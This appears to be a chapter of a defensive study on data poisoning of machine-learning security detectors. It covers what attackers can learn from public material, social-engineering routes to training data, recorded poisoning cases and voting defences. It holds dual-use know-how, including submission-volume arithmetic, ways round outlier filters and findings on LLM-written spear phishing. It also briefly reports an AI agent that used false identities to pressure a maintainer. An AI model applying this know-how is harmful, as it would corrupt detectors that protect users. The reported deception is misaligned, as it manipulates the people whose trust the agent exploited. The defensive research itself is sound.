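Imagine a company that sells a malware classifier for Windows programs. Its engineers publish research, its manuals are online, and it is hiring.

Two of the engineers have written a conference paper. Such papers usually give enough detail to reproduce the method, so readers learn the algorithm (decision trees), its main settings and the groups of features it uses. But the engineers say the commercial version has further features, which they don't describe. An outsider can't tell whether the published features are 20% of the total or 60%, a difference that mattered a lot in the FAIL experiments.

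An exercise in the ATLAS catalogue suggests how much a published paper can help an attacker. A security company's research team tested the company's own detector for traffic between malware and its operators. Using a public paper and data similar to the company's, the team built a model that performed about as well as the real one. It then queried the model and adjusted its samples until they evaded detection. The exercise tested evasion rather than poisoning, and because the team worked for the company, it could check that its data and results were similar to the real ones, which an outsider with the same paper would have had to guess.

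The engineers tested their method on a public dataset that comes with exact feature definitions. If the commercial detector uses the same features, an attacker knows part of the feature mapping φ exactly and has labelled samples to train a surrogate on. The attacker may also learn a data source from the dataset, because its maintainers normally explain where the files and labels came from, but can't learn from it which files the vendor trains on.

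An outsider may already have part of a private training set. Yang, Lie and Papernot call information about well-known malware and benign software "semipublic", so they assumed that their attacker had a tenth of the initial training data, which for Windows was about 470 malicious and 1,760 benign files. They did not measure this share, and it may be far too high for a vendor that trains on hundreds of millions of files. But an attacker without the actual training files may do almost as well with similar ones, as in the FAIL experiments.

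An attacker can also learn from published attacks. Yang, Lie and Papernot took their list of modifiable Windows features from earlier research, and a real attacker could do the same.

The vendor has also published the code that converts files into features. Code leaves an attacker less to guess than a paper does, because it shows details such as how the detector counts or rounds a value. Configuration files stored with the code may reveal the algorithm's settings, and example scripts sometimes name a data source. The attacker's main uncertainty is whether the commercial product still runs the same version.

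A patent has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to build it. The vendor's patent covers a reputation score for files, which is a feature the paper left out. It also covers a way of choosing new files for retraining, which exposes part of the data pipeline. Patents are less reliable than code because lawyers draft them broadly to cover alternatives the company may never have built, and an old patent may describe a design the engineers have since abandoned.

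The job advertisements list experience with a particular machine-learning library and with "partner feeds" of new malware as requirements. These requirements suggest the algorithm and a data source, but they don't establish the features or samples. An advertisement may also describe what a company hopes to build. Advertisements are most useful for confirming other evidence. For example, a requirement for experience with a decision-tree library would support other evidence that the detector uses decision trees.

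Finally, an attacker can read in the product manual that the software uploads unfamiliar files to the vendor and receives an updated model every month. Customers have good reason to want to know this. The attacker learns a data source and roughly how often the vendor retrains the model, but little about the features or algorithm.

| | What the attacker can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
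| Features | The main groups, some of them exactly, and the existence of a reputation score | The remaining features and how the vendor calculates the score |
| Algorithm | Decision trees, with the settings from the paper | Current settings and the threshold for an alarm |
| Training samples | Similar files from a public dataset | The vendor's own files |
| Data sources | Customers' machines and partner feeds | Which feeds, and how much the vendor takes from each |
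| Collection | A general method, if the patent is still accurate | Whether the vendor will collect a particular file |
| Labelling | How the public dataset got its labels | How the vendor labels new files |

This is a well-informed grey-box attacker. The last two rows matter most for poisoning, but open sources reveal the least about them. Suppose the attacker needs 100 poisoned files in the training set, and 89% of the submitted files keep a benign label, as in the VirusTotal test by Suciu and colleagues. If the vendor collects half of the files strangers submit, the attacker needs to submit about 225. If it collects one in 100, the attacker needs to submit about 11,200. An attacker who doesn't know the collection rate will either send too few files to have any effect or risk sending so many that somebody notices.

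A low selection rate is quite plausible. In most of the tests by Yang, Lie and Papernot, the company's analysts could inspect only 500 of 6,212 new Windows files, or 8%.

A company that buys a network intrusion detector has little or no information about the model inside, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. Its staff can't reveal features they have never seen, so the most useful thing they can expose may be the product's name. An organisation that builds its own detector from open-source software exposes more about the features and algorithm, but it may train on its own normal traffic, which an outsider is unlikely to find in public.

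### How much do language models speed this up?

An attacker can use a language model to find every mention of a feature in a vendor's papers, patents and manuals. This presumably saves some time, but it is harder to say how much.

Neupane, Fernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts and Risk of Generative AI Technology on Cyber Defense*, argued that language models would spare attackers much of the manual work of researching targets. They cite a report by the security company Darktrace that spam emails with markedly improved English rose 135% between January and February 2023. That figure is more than three years old and concerns how well attackers write, not how fast they learn about a target. Krawczyk and colleagues wrote in 2026 that easily available AI tools may let people without technical skills carry out complex attacks. Neither source measures how much faster language models make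 research on a target.

A useful experiment would give two groups the same public documents, let only one group use a language model, and compare how long each group took and how many facts about the detector it got right.

Even if a language model greatly speeds up the reading, a single attack might not get much faster. Suppose that reading everything public about the imagined vendor takes 40 hours, and a model cuts this to four. If the attacker then has to wait a month for the next retraining, the attack gets shorter by less than one week out of about five. The speed-up would matter more to an attacker who wanted to compare 50 vendors and pick the most exposed, since the reading would fall from 2,000 hours to 200. I therefore expect language models to help attackers more with considering many targets than with learning more about any one of them.

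Language models can also invent information. ATLAS has an entry on software packages, organisations and web addresses that they make up, and it notes that different models can invent the same ones, so asking a second model is a poor check. If an attacker built an invented detector feature into the surrogate, their own tests would be misleading.

### The dispute over secrecy

MITRE advises companies to limit what they publish about the data, algorithms and model designs used in their products, or representative of those used. It also suggests care in disclosing researchers' names and department structures, because outsiders may be able to infer techniques from them. Withholding this information is meant to make attacks take more effort. The FAIL experiments support doing so for details of a detector's features, at least against clean-label attacks.

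But if every vendor followed the advice fully, outsiders could test very little. Krawczyk and colleagues say that good security datasets are already scarce, and that existing ones are often proprietary and often unrepresentative of real threats. Researchers found many of the weaknesses described above because they had EMBER, Drebin's dataset and public traffic captures to attack, and a criminal who found the same weaknesses would have no reason to disclose them.

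In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, holds that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This works because the owner can quickly replace a leaked key. A detector's secret features partly serve as a key, but experts can guess some of them, and replacing them means redesigning and retraining the detector. A vendor that relies on their secrecy therefore remains vulnerable for a long time after a leak.

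Withholding one part of a system may also achieve little once the other parts are public. In 2019, OpenAI published a technical description of GPT-2 but held back the full model over fears of misuse. MITRE records that researchers at Brown University replicated the model from the published information and other open materials before OpenAI released it. The replication took skill and computing power, so withholding the model hindered others but didn't stop them.

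I think the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because researchers and poisoners don't need all the same details. Researchers need data, feature definitions and a reproducible method. They can usually work without knowing which feeds a vendor currently uses, how it selects files or how it settles disputed labels. Those details help a poisoner, so keeping them private gives some protection and does little harm to research.

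Deciding whether to publish a detector's features is hard, because both attackers and outside researchers want them. A vendor could publish a research version of its detector with public features and keep extra ones secret in the commercial version. But researchers would then be testing a detector that no customer uses, and their results might not apply to the commercial one.

### What a defender can audit and withhold

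A vendor can measure its exposure by asking someone with no inside knowledge to read its public material and write down what they believe about the detector's features, algorithm, data sources, collection and labelling. The engineers then check which answers are right. Reviewing all the material together matters because a job advertisement that looks harmless alone may confirm a guess from a patent.

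The vendor can also train a surrogate from those answers, design poison against the surrogate, and test that poison on a private copy of the detector. If the detector withstands this poison but fails when the tester has full knowledge of it, the vendor should fix that weakness before worrying about what its job advertisements reveal.

The details most worth withholding are the unpublished features, the feeds, the rule for selecting new files and the way the vendor resolves conflicting labels. The vendor can tell customers in the manual that the software uploads files, but leave out which of those files enter training. MITRE also suggests computing features in the cloud, so that an attacker can't study the process on their own machine. However, customers must then send more data to the vendor and may lose some protection when offline. Moving the computation to the cloud also doesn't hide features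 that the vendor has already described in a paper.

Deleting old material is a weak remedy, because other people may have kept copies. When a sensitive detail is already public, the vendor can instead make it out of date. Changing the rule for selecting files will probably take much less work than redesigning the features, and an attacker who relies on the old patent won't know that the rule has changed.

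## How can social engineering give access to the training data?

Social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access, information or trust, can give an attacker control over which files the imagined vendor collects and how it labels them. Reading public information about the vendor doesn't give the attacker that control. Neupane and colleagues define deception as making a target accept a specific false version of reality so that the target acts to the deceiver's benefit. A poisoner benefits most when the target gives them write access to a dataset, changes a label, or accepts a contribution without checking it closely.

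Write access makes poisoning much easier. The simple detector in the worked example kept values above 25 out of its training data, so the attacker needed eight values of 24 to get an attack of 26 through. An attacker who can write directly to the stored data bypasses the alarm and needs only a single value of 112. In the malware example, getting 100 poisoned files into the imagined vendor's training set could take about 11,200 public submissions. An attacker with write access to the data store can add the 100 files directly, and one with access to the labelling tool can relabel files the vendor already holds without submitting any.

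### Four routes to the data

An attacker might steal the login of someone who manages the training data or its labels. They might earn trust as a contributor to a dataset or code project that the vendor depends on. They might recruit an employee at the company or get someone hired there under a false identity. Or they might trick an analyst into approving a wrong label, without getting into any system. The table compares these routes with ordinary public submission, which requires no deception.

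| Route | What the attacker can now do | What the attacker can now learn | Control most likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public submission | Add samples, but not choose their labels | Nothing about the detector | Filtering of collected files |
| Stolen credentials | Anything the account can do, perhaps including changing labels | Often the training data, which turns a black-box attacker into a grey-box one | A second login check, and few accounts with write access |
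| Trusted contributor | Add samples or code with little review | Usually little, because a shared project is already public | Review of each change by someone other than its author |
| Insider | Anything the job allows | Up to white-box knowledge, depending on the job | Staff screening, limited access, and a second person's approval for changes |
| Deceived analyst | Get particular samples mislabelled | Almost nothing | A second label based on independent evidence |

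Bitdefender, a security company, classes insiders and compromised contractors as white-box attackers. That description fits an engineer who trains the detector, but a contractor who only labels files may know less about the features than an outsider who has read the company's papers. The contractor can still do a lot of harm, because wrong labels can poison the detector even if the attacker knows nothing about the features.

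Most of the controls are ordinary security practices applied to data. *Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends screening development staff, logging changes to the data, and storing training data separately, with restricted access. It also recommends giving people only the access they need. For example, an engineer who builds an application may need to read the data but not change it. Another recommended control is to record a hash of each dataset entry, which is a short code that changes if the entry does. This would reveal that someone had altered a file after the company approved it, but it would not help if someone got a bad file approved.

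### Stolen credentials and AI-written phishing

A common way to steal a login is phishing, in which a false message persuades someone to open a link or hand over a password. The largest test of personalised phishing by language models is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which emailed 7,741 people as part of a university's awareness training. Some received a generic message, and others received one that language models had personalised using public information about them.

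| Type of email | Emails delivered | People who clicked | Share of delivered emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by language models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a language model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The researchers report 10.0% for the personalised AI emails because they divide by emails sent instead of emails delivered. They conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. The personalised AI emails went only to people with public information online, while the generic emails also went to a large default group, which clicked less. Among people with a small amount of public information, 12.7% clicked on the personalised AI emails and 7.6% on the generic AI ones. This suggests that personalisation increased the click rate by about two-thirds,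 but the comparison is rough because the averages imply that few people in that group received generic emails.

People with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on a personalised AI-written email, with a click rate of 6.3%. When the models had more material, they tended to paraphrase it, and the emails kept fewer concrete details. Removing staff pages from a website may therefore protect people less than it seems, although an attacker can still use those pages to choose whom to deceive.

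Another experiment found no gap between AI and human writers. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated emails, 54% on emails by human experts, 56% on AI emails written with human help, and 12% on ordinary phishing emails. But the experiment had only 101 participants, with about 25 in each group, so a result of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

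The comparison with experts was also uneven. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and had stated where they worked or studied, which may have made them easier to persuade than employees who weren't expecting anything. The study shows that 2024 models could research a person and write a convincing message without help, but not that they matched a human expert who put the same effort into each target.

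Two other studies from 2026 measured opinions instead of clicks. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) had 180 US workers rate simulated AI-written messages with four levels of workplace detail. With each extra level, the odds that someone said they'd open the link rose by 28%, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Among those who wouldn't open the link, more detail led to fewer reports and more deletions, which could hurt a company whose security team relies on reports to detect attacks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails.

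None of these studies tested people who manage training data, and a click doesn't by itself give an attacker a password, let alone write access. Still, the click rates suggest why the number of accounts matters. If 20 employees can change a vendor's training data and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88%. With only three such employees, it is 27%. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the Czybik study's five researchers work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

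Filtering emails is a less certain defence. The university's commercial filters flagged only one of 3,949 emails in the field study. Heiding and colleagues found that a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detected 97.25% of 363 phishing emails without a false alarm. However, they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails, so the model could wrongly flag one legitimate email in ten and still have a fair chance of raising no false alarms.

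Language models are most useful to an attacker with thousands of targets. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of a personalised AI email at about three cents, while writing 100 by hand took nearly 12 hours. But a vendor may have only 20 people worth deceiving, and an attacker could write to all of them by hand in under two and a half hours and get a higher click rate. Cheap phishing matters more for vendors as a group, because one attacker can try many of them. The field study used fairly small, self-hosted models, so current commercial models might write better emails, which would also help against a single vendor.

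Poisoning lasts longer than the more direct uses an attacker might have for a stolen login, such as stealing data. A company can cancel a stolen password in minutes, but the false records stay in the training set until someone finds them. In the meantime, the vendor sends customers a detector trained on those records in an ordinary update.

### A contributor who earns trust

XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include. In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor in it. Here, "backdoor" means hidden code that lets an outsider run commands on a machine, not a model's learned response to a trigger. Jia Tan had gained the power to change this shared project by earning its maintainer's trust. The case is well documented, though it did not involve a detector's training data.

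*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the deception through public messages and code records. Jia Tan sent a harmless first change in October 2021 and then did useful work. During 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer, an unpaid volunteer, to share control. Within 14 months of that first change, Jia Tan could change the project directly. Jia Tan added the malicious code in February 2024. It reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems, before the developer Andres Freund reported it about five weeks later.

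As The Intercept (2024) explains, becoming a co-maintainer allowed Jia Tan to add code without anyone's approval. This new capability matters more here than any new knowledge, because the project's code was already public. Checking who had published the new version wouldn't have helped, because the attacker was authorised to publish it, as Feross Aboukhadijeh, founder of the security company Socket, points out (quoted by Duo).

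Jia Tan hid much of the malicious code in binary test files, which are hard to read and which reviewers were unlikely to examine closely. A malware dataset consists mostly of such files. A trusted contributor could add a mislabelled program without hiding it, because it would look much like the hundreds of thousands of other programs in the dataset. To check the label, reviewers would have to analyse the program, which is far more work than reading a few lines of code.

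Spending more than two years on one target makes sense for a project that many organisations use, so the closest equivalent for a poisoner would be a public dataset or labelling tool that several vendors depend on. Altering a tool's code goes beyond data poisoning, but the tool could then produce wrong labels for everyone who used it. A vendor could protect itself by waiting before it adopts a new version. Two months would have been enough to avoid the XZ backdoor, but a malware vendor that waited that long would also train its detector on new malware two months late. It would be quicker to train a test detector on the new version and compare it with the old detector on trusted files, although this might miss a narrow attack on a few chosen files.

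An attacker may not always need a person to spend years building trust. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an AI agent that used false identities to pressure an open-source maintainer into accepting its code, though the maintainer refused.

### An impostor on the staff

In 2024, KnowBe4, a company that trains other organisations' employees to recognise deception, hired an impostor as a software engineer for its internal AI team. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024), the company's own account, reports that the applicant passed four video interviews, a reference check and a background check. The background check came back clear because the applicant had stolen a real American's identity. The applicant's photograph was a stock picture altered with AI.

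The impostor's work computer began loading malware as soon as it arrived. Staff disconnected the computer about 25 minutes after security software flagged the activity. New employees had no access to production systems, and KnowBe4 says it lost no data. There is no sign that the impostor was interested in training data. Sjouwerman describes a scheme in which North Korean workers do the job they were hired for and send much of their pay to the government. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reports that they also collect company secrets. ITPro's *North Korean IT workers* cites US prosecutors who counted more than 300 companies affected by such scams.

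KnowBe4 caught this impostor because of the malware. Someone who did the job well and mislabelled a few files a week would have given the security software nothing to detect. Restricting new employees' access is a good precaution, but the XZ attacker worked for over a year before getting direct access, and an impostor on a salary has even less reason to hurry. Monitoring working hours might not help much either. OWASP lists changes made outside office hours as an example of suspicious activity, but Sjouwerman says that these workers work at night where they live so that they appear to be working during the American day.

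An employee whom the attacker recruits after they are hired is even harder to screen for, because their identity and references are genuine. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the training data is a better control. OWASP recommends separating the people who write, review and deploy changes to an AI agent's settings and feedback data, and the same rule could apply to a detector's labels. Requiring approval makes poisoning harder for an insider but also slows other employees' work, so a company might reserve it for changes to existing labels and for large additions.

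### An analyst who approves a wrong label

Some companies ask analysts to label the files that are hardest for their automatic systems to classify. An analyst may rely partly on other people's reports about a file, or on the submitter's description of it, which an attacker can falsify. Misleading the analyst doesn't give the attacker an account and reveals little about the detector, but it can turn a clean-label attack into one with wrong labels, at least for the files the analyst sees.

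It is unclear how often this would work. The experiments on drift detectors assumed that analysts labelled everything correctly. In the closest test, from 2021, professional threat hunters accepted most of the false threat reports they were given, but these were short texts, not files they could analyse.

Suppose an analyst wrongly approves 5% of an attacker's malicious files. To get 100 wrong labels, the attacker needs 2,000 files reviewed, which could take a long time if the company reviews only a few hundred each time it retrains. If two analysts must agree and their mistakes are independent, the approval rate falls to 0.25%, and the attacker needs 40,000 files reviewed. But two analysts who read the same false report will tend to make the same mistake, so the second review adds little protection. The second analyst should work from evidence that the submitter couldn't influence, such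 as the program's behaviour when it runs in isolation. An analyst might also label a whole group of similar files at once, in which case one successful deception could be enough.

Attackers can sometimes get samples mislabelled without deceiving a person, as Bi-Iocane did by fooling antivirus engines. In *Trust under siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) similarly add tiny malicious patterns to harmless Android apps so that the engines flag them. Getting malware labelled as harmless is harder, so an attacker who wants that has more reason to try to deceive an analyst who can overrule the engines.

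### Has anyone done this to a detector?

A web search found no public case of someone using deception to reach a detector's training data. The search didn't cover incident databases, so it may have missed one. According to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, the company checked analyst reports and surveys and found no estimate of how often data poisoning of any kind occurs.

A lack of public cases is weak evidence that the attacks don't happen. The XZ backdoor and KnowBe4's impostor both left malicious code that someone could find, whereas a wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake. A company that found 100 wrong labels might correct them and retrain without asking who had made them. But attackers may have little need for any of the four routes. They can change malware until it gets past the detector without any access to the training data, and anyone can submit files to a public feed. Spending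 months deceiving a vendor's staff would be worthwhile only if those easier methods failed or the attacker wanted a lasting effect.

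## Which attackers should a defender plan for, and which defences work?

If attackers prefer the easiest method that works, a defender should plan first for the attackers who need the least to succeed. Identifying them requires evidence about real companies and attacks, but most of the existing evidence covers machine learning in general rather than security detectors.

### How often can outsiders reach the training data?

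Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. To plant and use a backdoor, an attacker usually needs access to the training data and a way to send inputs to the finished model, and only 4.7% of participants allowed outsiders both.

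The survey also compared these answers with what researchers assume. In 13 of 16 published poisoning attacks, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. Few participants took 10% to 30% of their data from public sources; most took either none or a large part. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often overestimate what an attacker can do.

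That criticism fits the attacks meant to do general damage, but not the backdoors on network flows that worked with 0.1% of the data poisoned. The comparison is also loose, because the share of data from public sources is only an upper limit on what one attacker could alter. A company that takes 60% of its data from the web may face an attacker who can change only a thousandth of it, which is still enough for some attacks.

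Outsiders who can't reach a company's finished dataset can still poison it by writing to the public sources it comes from. Among the participants who reported that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, and 17% took more than half. In addition, 48.1% of all participants fine-tuned models that somebody else had trained, which exposes them to an attacker who supplies the model, like the one who taught a model to dismiss every alert about Alice.

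Grosse and colleagues point out that participants could only report the channels they knew about, so the real threat may be greater. About one in eight companies was in cybersecurity, and the analysis didn't consider whether access varied by industry, which it very probably does. A vendor of malware detectors has to train on files from outsiders, and the attacker always controls the malware that the finished detector will examine. The 71.6% figure therefore gives such a vendor little reassurance, though it may be fairly accurate for a bank that trains a model on its own records.

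### Do real attackers need sophisticated methods?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers get past machine-learning detectors with simple tricks, while researchers mostly study attacks that calculate the best change to each input.

Their main evidence came from a security company's detector for phishing pages. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers checked 4,600 of these pages before finding 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, or changed the style of a company's name, and some of these tricks are decades old. The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned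 six.

They also describe how Facebook blocks spam in four layers, which look for automated activity, stolen or fake accounts, unusual behaviour and finally forbidden content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. An attacker who wanted to study the content classifier would first have to get past the other three layers, most of which have little to do with it.

The effort an attack takes explains much of this. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why his company should prioritise such attacks when plenty of more common ones already get past detection. Researchers often measure effort by the number of queries an attacker sends, but Apruzzese and colleagues show that this can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the winning team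 had two people and finished after 42 days, partly because they waited to see how others did, while the third-placed team was one person who finished after 12 days.

Parts of this argument are open to good objections. All the case studies concern evasion, so they can't show how often anyone poisons training data. The phishing pages were also ones the detector was uncertain about, so the sample would have excluded any page optimised well enough to get a confident pass. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they would have to ask the attackers to be certain how the pages were made.

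Attackers may be able to run a similar search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats trying random changes to a file and keeping the ones that work best as similar to the gradient-based attack it tested. Trial and error also worked well in the study of poisoned malware feeds.

In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It relies on the earlier work for this, so it adds little new evidence. But somebody would probably have published a counterexample by then if the claim were badly wrong.

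The cost argument should apply at least as strongly to poisoning, because a poisoner gets slower feedback than an evader. That is a reason to expect poisoners to be few and to use crude methods at high volume.

### What the recorded attempts prove

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that both poisoning and evasion occur in practice, though less often than ordinary security incidents. Public reports give some detail on two attempts to poison security systems.

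MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes a poisoning case that involved VirusTotal. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of the ATLAS record, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples containing equivalent text to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that all the samples had the same compile time and that somebody had made them from one original with a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some of the variants didn't run but still received the ransomware family's label.

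This proves that somebody flooded a shared source of training data with machine-made variants, but not that any company trained on them, that any detector changed, or that poisoning was the purpose. The person might have been testing the tool. The ATLAS record lists the attacker as unknown. Whoever submitted the files needed only the ability to do so, not access to a detector or direct control over labels. A detector trained on the files might have learned to classify broken, harmless programs as ransomware.

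The motive is clearer in the other case. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes spammers who reported large amounts of their own spam to Gmail as "not spam" to train the filter to let it through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them changed the filter.

The spammers needed Gmail accounts and the knowledge that the filter learned from users' reports. Anyone with an account can submit a report, and each report is a label, so the spammers had direct control over labels, which most of the attackers in the experiments lacked.

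Neither case shows any damage. Both involved attackers with black-box knowledge who used an ordinary public channel at high volume, so defenders should plan for this kind of attacker first. The next priority is an outsider who can cause data to be mislabelled, because wrong labels caused much of the harm in the experiments. Someone with a stolen login, a job at the company or a dataset to offer is probably rarer but could do more damage with less effort. The white-box outsider is the least likely attacker and is useful mainly for testing defences.

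### Matching defences to what the attacker can do

No single defence covers all these attackers. It helps to sort defences by the capability they take away:

| What the attacker can do | Defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the stored data | Access control and a signed record of every change | An insider can sign a bad change |
| Flood a public source | Limits on each contributor and on near-identical files | Attackers can buy more accounts |
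| Manipulate labels | A second label based on different evidence | Both labels may share a blind spot |
| Add conspicuous samples | Filtering of outliers | Ordinary-looking poison passes |
| Get poison into the next release | Delayed or staged retraining | Customers wait longer for protection |
| Add a few samples of any kind | Separate models that vote | Lower accuracy, and a limit that a large feed can exceed |

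A record of where each file came from makes recovery from poisoning much easier, though it doesn't stop anyone from submitting poison. A company that finds 100 bad files from one contributor can remove everything else that contributor sent and retrain. Without the record, it can remove only the files it has found. The company also needs the record to enforce a limit on each contributor.

Bursztein recommends such limits, or giving less weight to each further example from the same user. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example needs to submit 11,200 files to the imagined malware vendor, which accepts no more than 50 from each account. The attacker now needs 224 accounts, which is a real obstacle for an amateur, but Bursztein notes that limits of this kind have created a busy market in accounts. A limit on near-identical files applies no matter which accounts send them. It would have suited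 the VirusTotal case well, because the variants could be recognised by what they had in common.

A second label is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Bi-Iocane got malware past 13 antivirus engines at once, so a fourteenth of the same kind would add little. Running the program in isolation and watching what it does gives different evidence, but takes much longer than scanning a file. A company could reserve this slower check for files whose label disagrees with that of a nearly identical file. This would flag mislabelled near-copies if the company already held the original with its correct label. It would also flag some correctly labelled files, such as a legitimate installer to which a criminal has added malware, but those are worth an analyst's time anyway.

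Outlier filters need few resources and catch crude poison, such as the giant dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes, but they did poorly against the ordinary-looking poison from pGAN and Bi-Iocane.

Delaying training on new files helps because antivirus companies revise their verdicts as they learn more about a file. A vendor that holds new files for a few weeks and then rescans them will correct some of the wrong labels, and may notice a flood of files before training on it. In the meantime, the vendor can use ordinary signatures to protect customers from new malware.

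Staged retraining means testing the new detector before relying on it. Bursztein suggests running it alongside the old one on the same traffic and comparing their outputs, and requiring it to pass a test on a trusted set of examples before release. That test is good at catching general damage but can easily miss a backdoor or an attack on a single program.

Comparing the two detectors' verdicts on real traffic covers more cases. If they disagree about 1,000 of a million files, analysts can examine those whose verdict changed from malicious to benign. That would reveal an attack meant to protect malware already in circulation, but not a backdoor whose trigger the attacker hasn't used yet.

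### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

A defence can look perfect when the attacker in the test doesn't know about it. In the worked example, eight values of 24 added to 100 clean ones got an attack of 26 past the simple detector. Suppose the defender adds a filter that removes every value above 20 before training. If the attacker sends the same eight values, the filter removes them all and the limit stays at 25, so the detector catches the attack.

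An attacker who knows about the filter sends values of exactly 20 instead. With 12 of them, the mean is (1,000 + 240) / 112 = 11.07 and the limit is 26.07, so the attack passes. The filter raises the number of poisoned values the attacker needs from eight to 12, so it gives some protection, but far from complete protection.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences against evasion from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, and got around seven of them. Some defences had only made the gradient useless to an attacker who calculated it in the standard way. Attacks designed for those defences could still exploit the underlying weaknesses.

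The same should be true of poisoning, which casts some doubt on defences tested only against existing attacks. But a defence that stops only uninformed attackers can still be worth having. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers are likely to be uninformed, and that researchers undervalue defences against them.

### A guarantee from 100 separate models

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. One such defence, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), splits the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains a model on each part and combines their predictions by vote.

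Suppose a company splits its training files into 100 parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each file to a part based on the file's contents, so adding a new file doesn't move any others. A poisoned file therefore enters only one part and can change at most one model's vote.

Say that 80 models call a certain file malicious and 20 call it benign. Each vote that the attacker changes takes one from the majority and gives it to the minority, so the gap of 60 shrinks by two. After 29 changes the vote is 51 to 49 and the verdict is still "malicious". The thirtieth makes it 50 to 50. In general, with a votes for the winner and b for the loser, the verdict survives any r insertions as long as:

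r < (a − b) / 2

Deleting a file also affects only one model. Altering a file can affect two, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. The outcome of the same vote is therefore guaranteed to hold against no more than 14 alterations.

The proof holds however the attacker chose the poison, so it doesn't need testing against new attacks. But it guarantees only that the poison won't change the verdict, not that the verdict is correct. It also covers only what the models learn separately. If all 100 models start from the same downloaded model, or the company sets one alarm threshold using files that an attacker can influence, poison in the shared component can affect every vote.

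*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting protects against backdoors on the further condition that the trigger doesn't work on models trained without poisoned data. Many of the triggers in the drift-detection experiments did work on such models, and voting can't fix a weakness that the clean models already have.

A limit of 29 poisoned files gives a large vendor little protection. A vendor that built up 100 million files over three years would have collected about 91,000 a day on average, so 29 files is 0.03% of one day's intake. The limit also applies to the whole training set, so an attacker who got one file accepted each day would pass it within a month. Bi-Iocane used about 100 files for each target, which is already over the limit. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that voting methods assume the poison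 is a small part of the data, and here that part has to be very small.

If the vendor used 1,000 parts and the vote still divided 80 to 20, a verdict would survive 299 insertions, but each model would learn from a thousandth of the data. With so little data, the models would be weaker and disagree more, so the vote would probably be closer and the verdict would survive fewer insertions.

Splitting the training data lowers accuracy, most of all on rare malware. If the vendor has only 50 files from one family and splits its data into 100 parts, at most 50 models will train on an example. The other 50 or more have to recognise the family by its resemblance to other files, and if they can't, the vote will miss it. A single model trained on all the data would have had all 50 examples.

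The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the verdict on at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions for handwritten digits, but against only nine for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The two training sets are of similar size (60,000 and 50,000 images), but photographs are harder to classify, so each model needs more of them. These figures don't measure how much accuracy a vendor of malware detectors would lose. The vendor could get a first estimate with little computation by training one model on a hundredth of its data and comparing it with the current detector.

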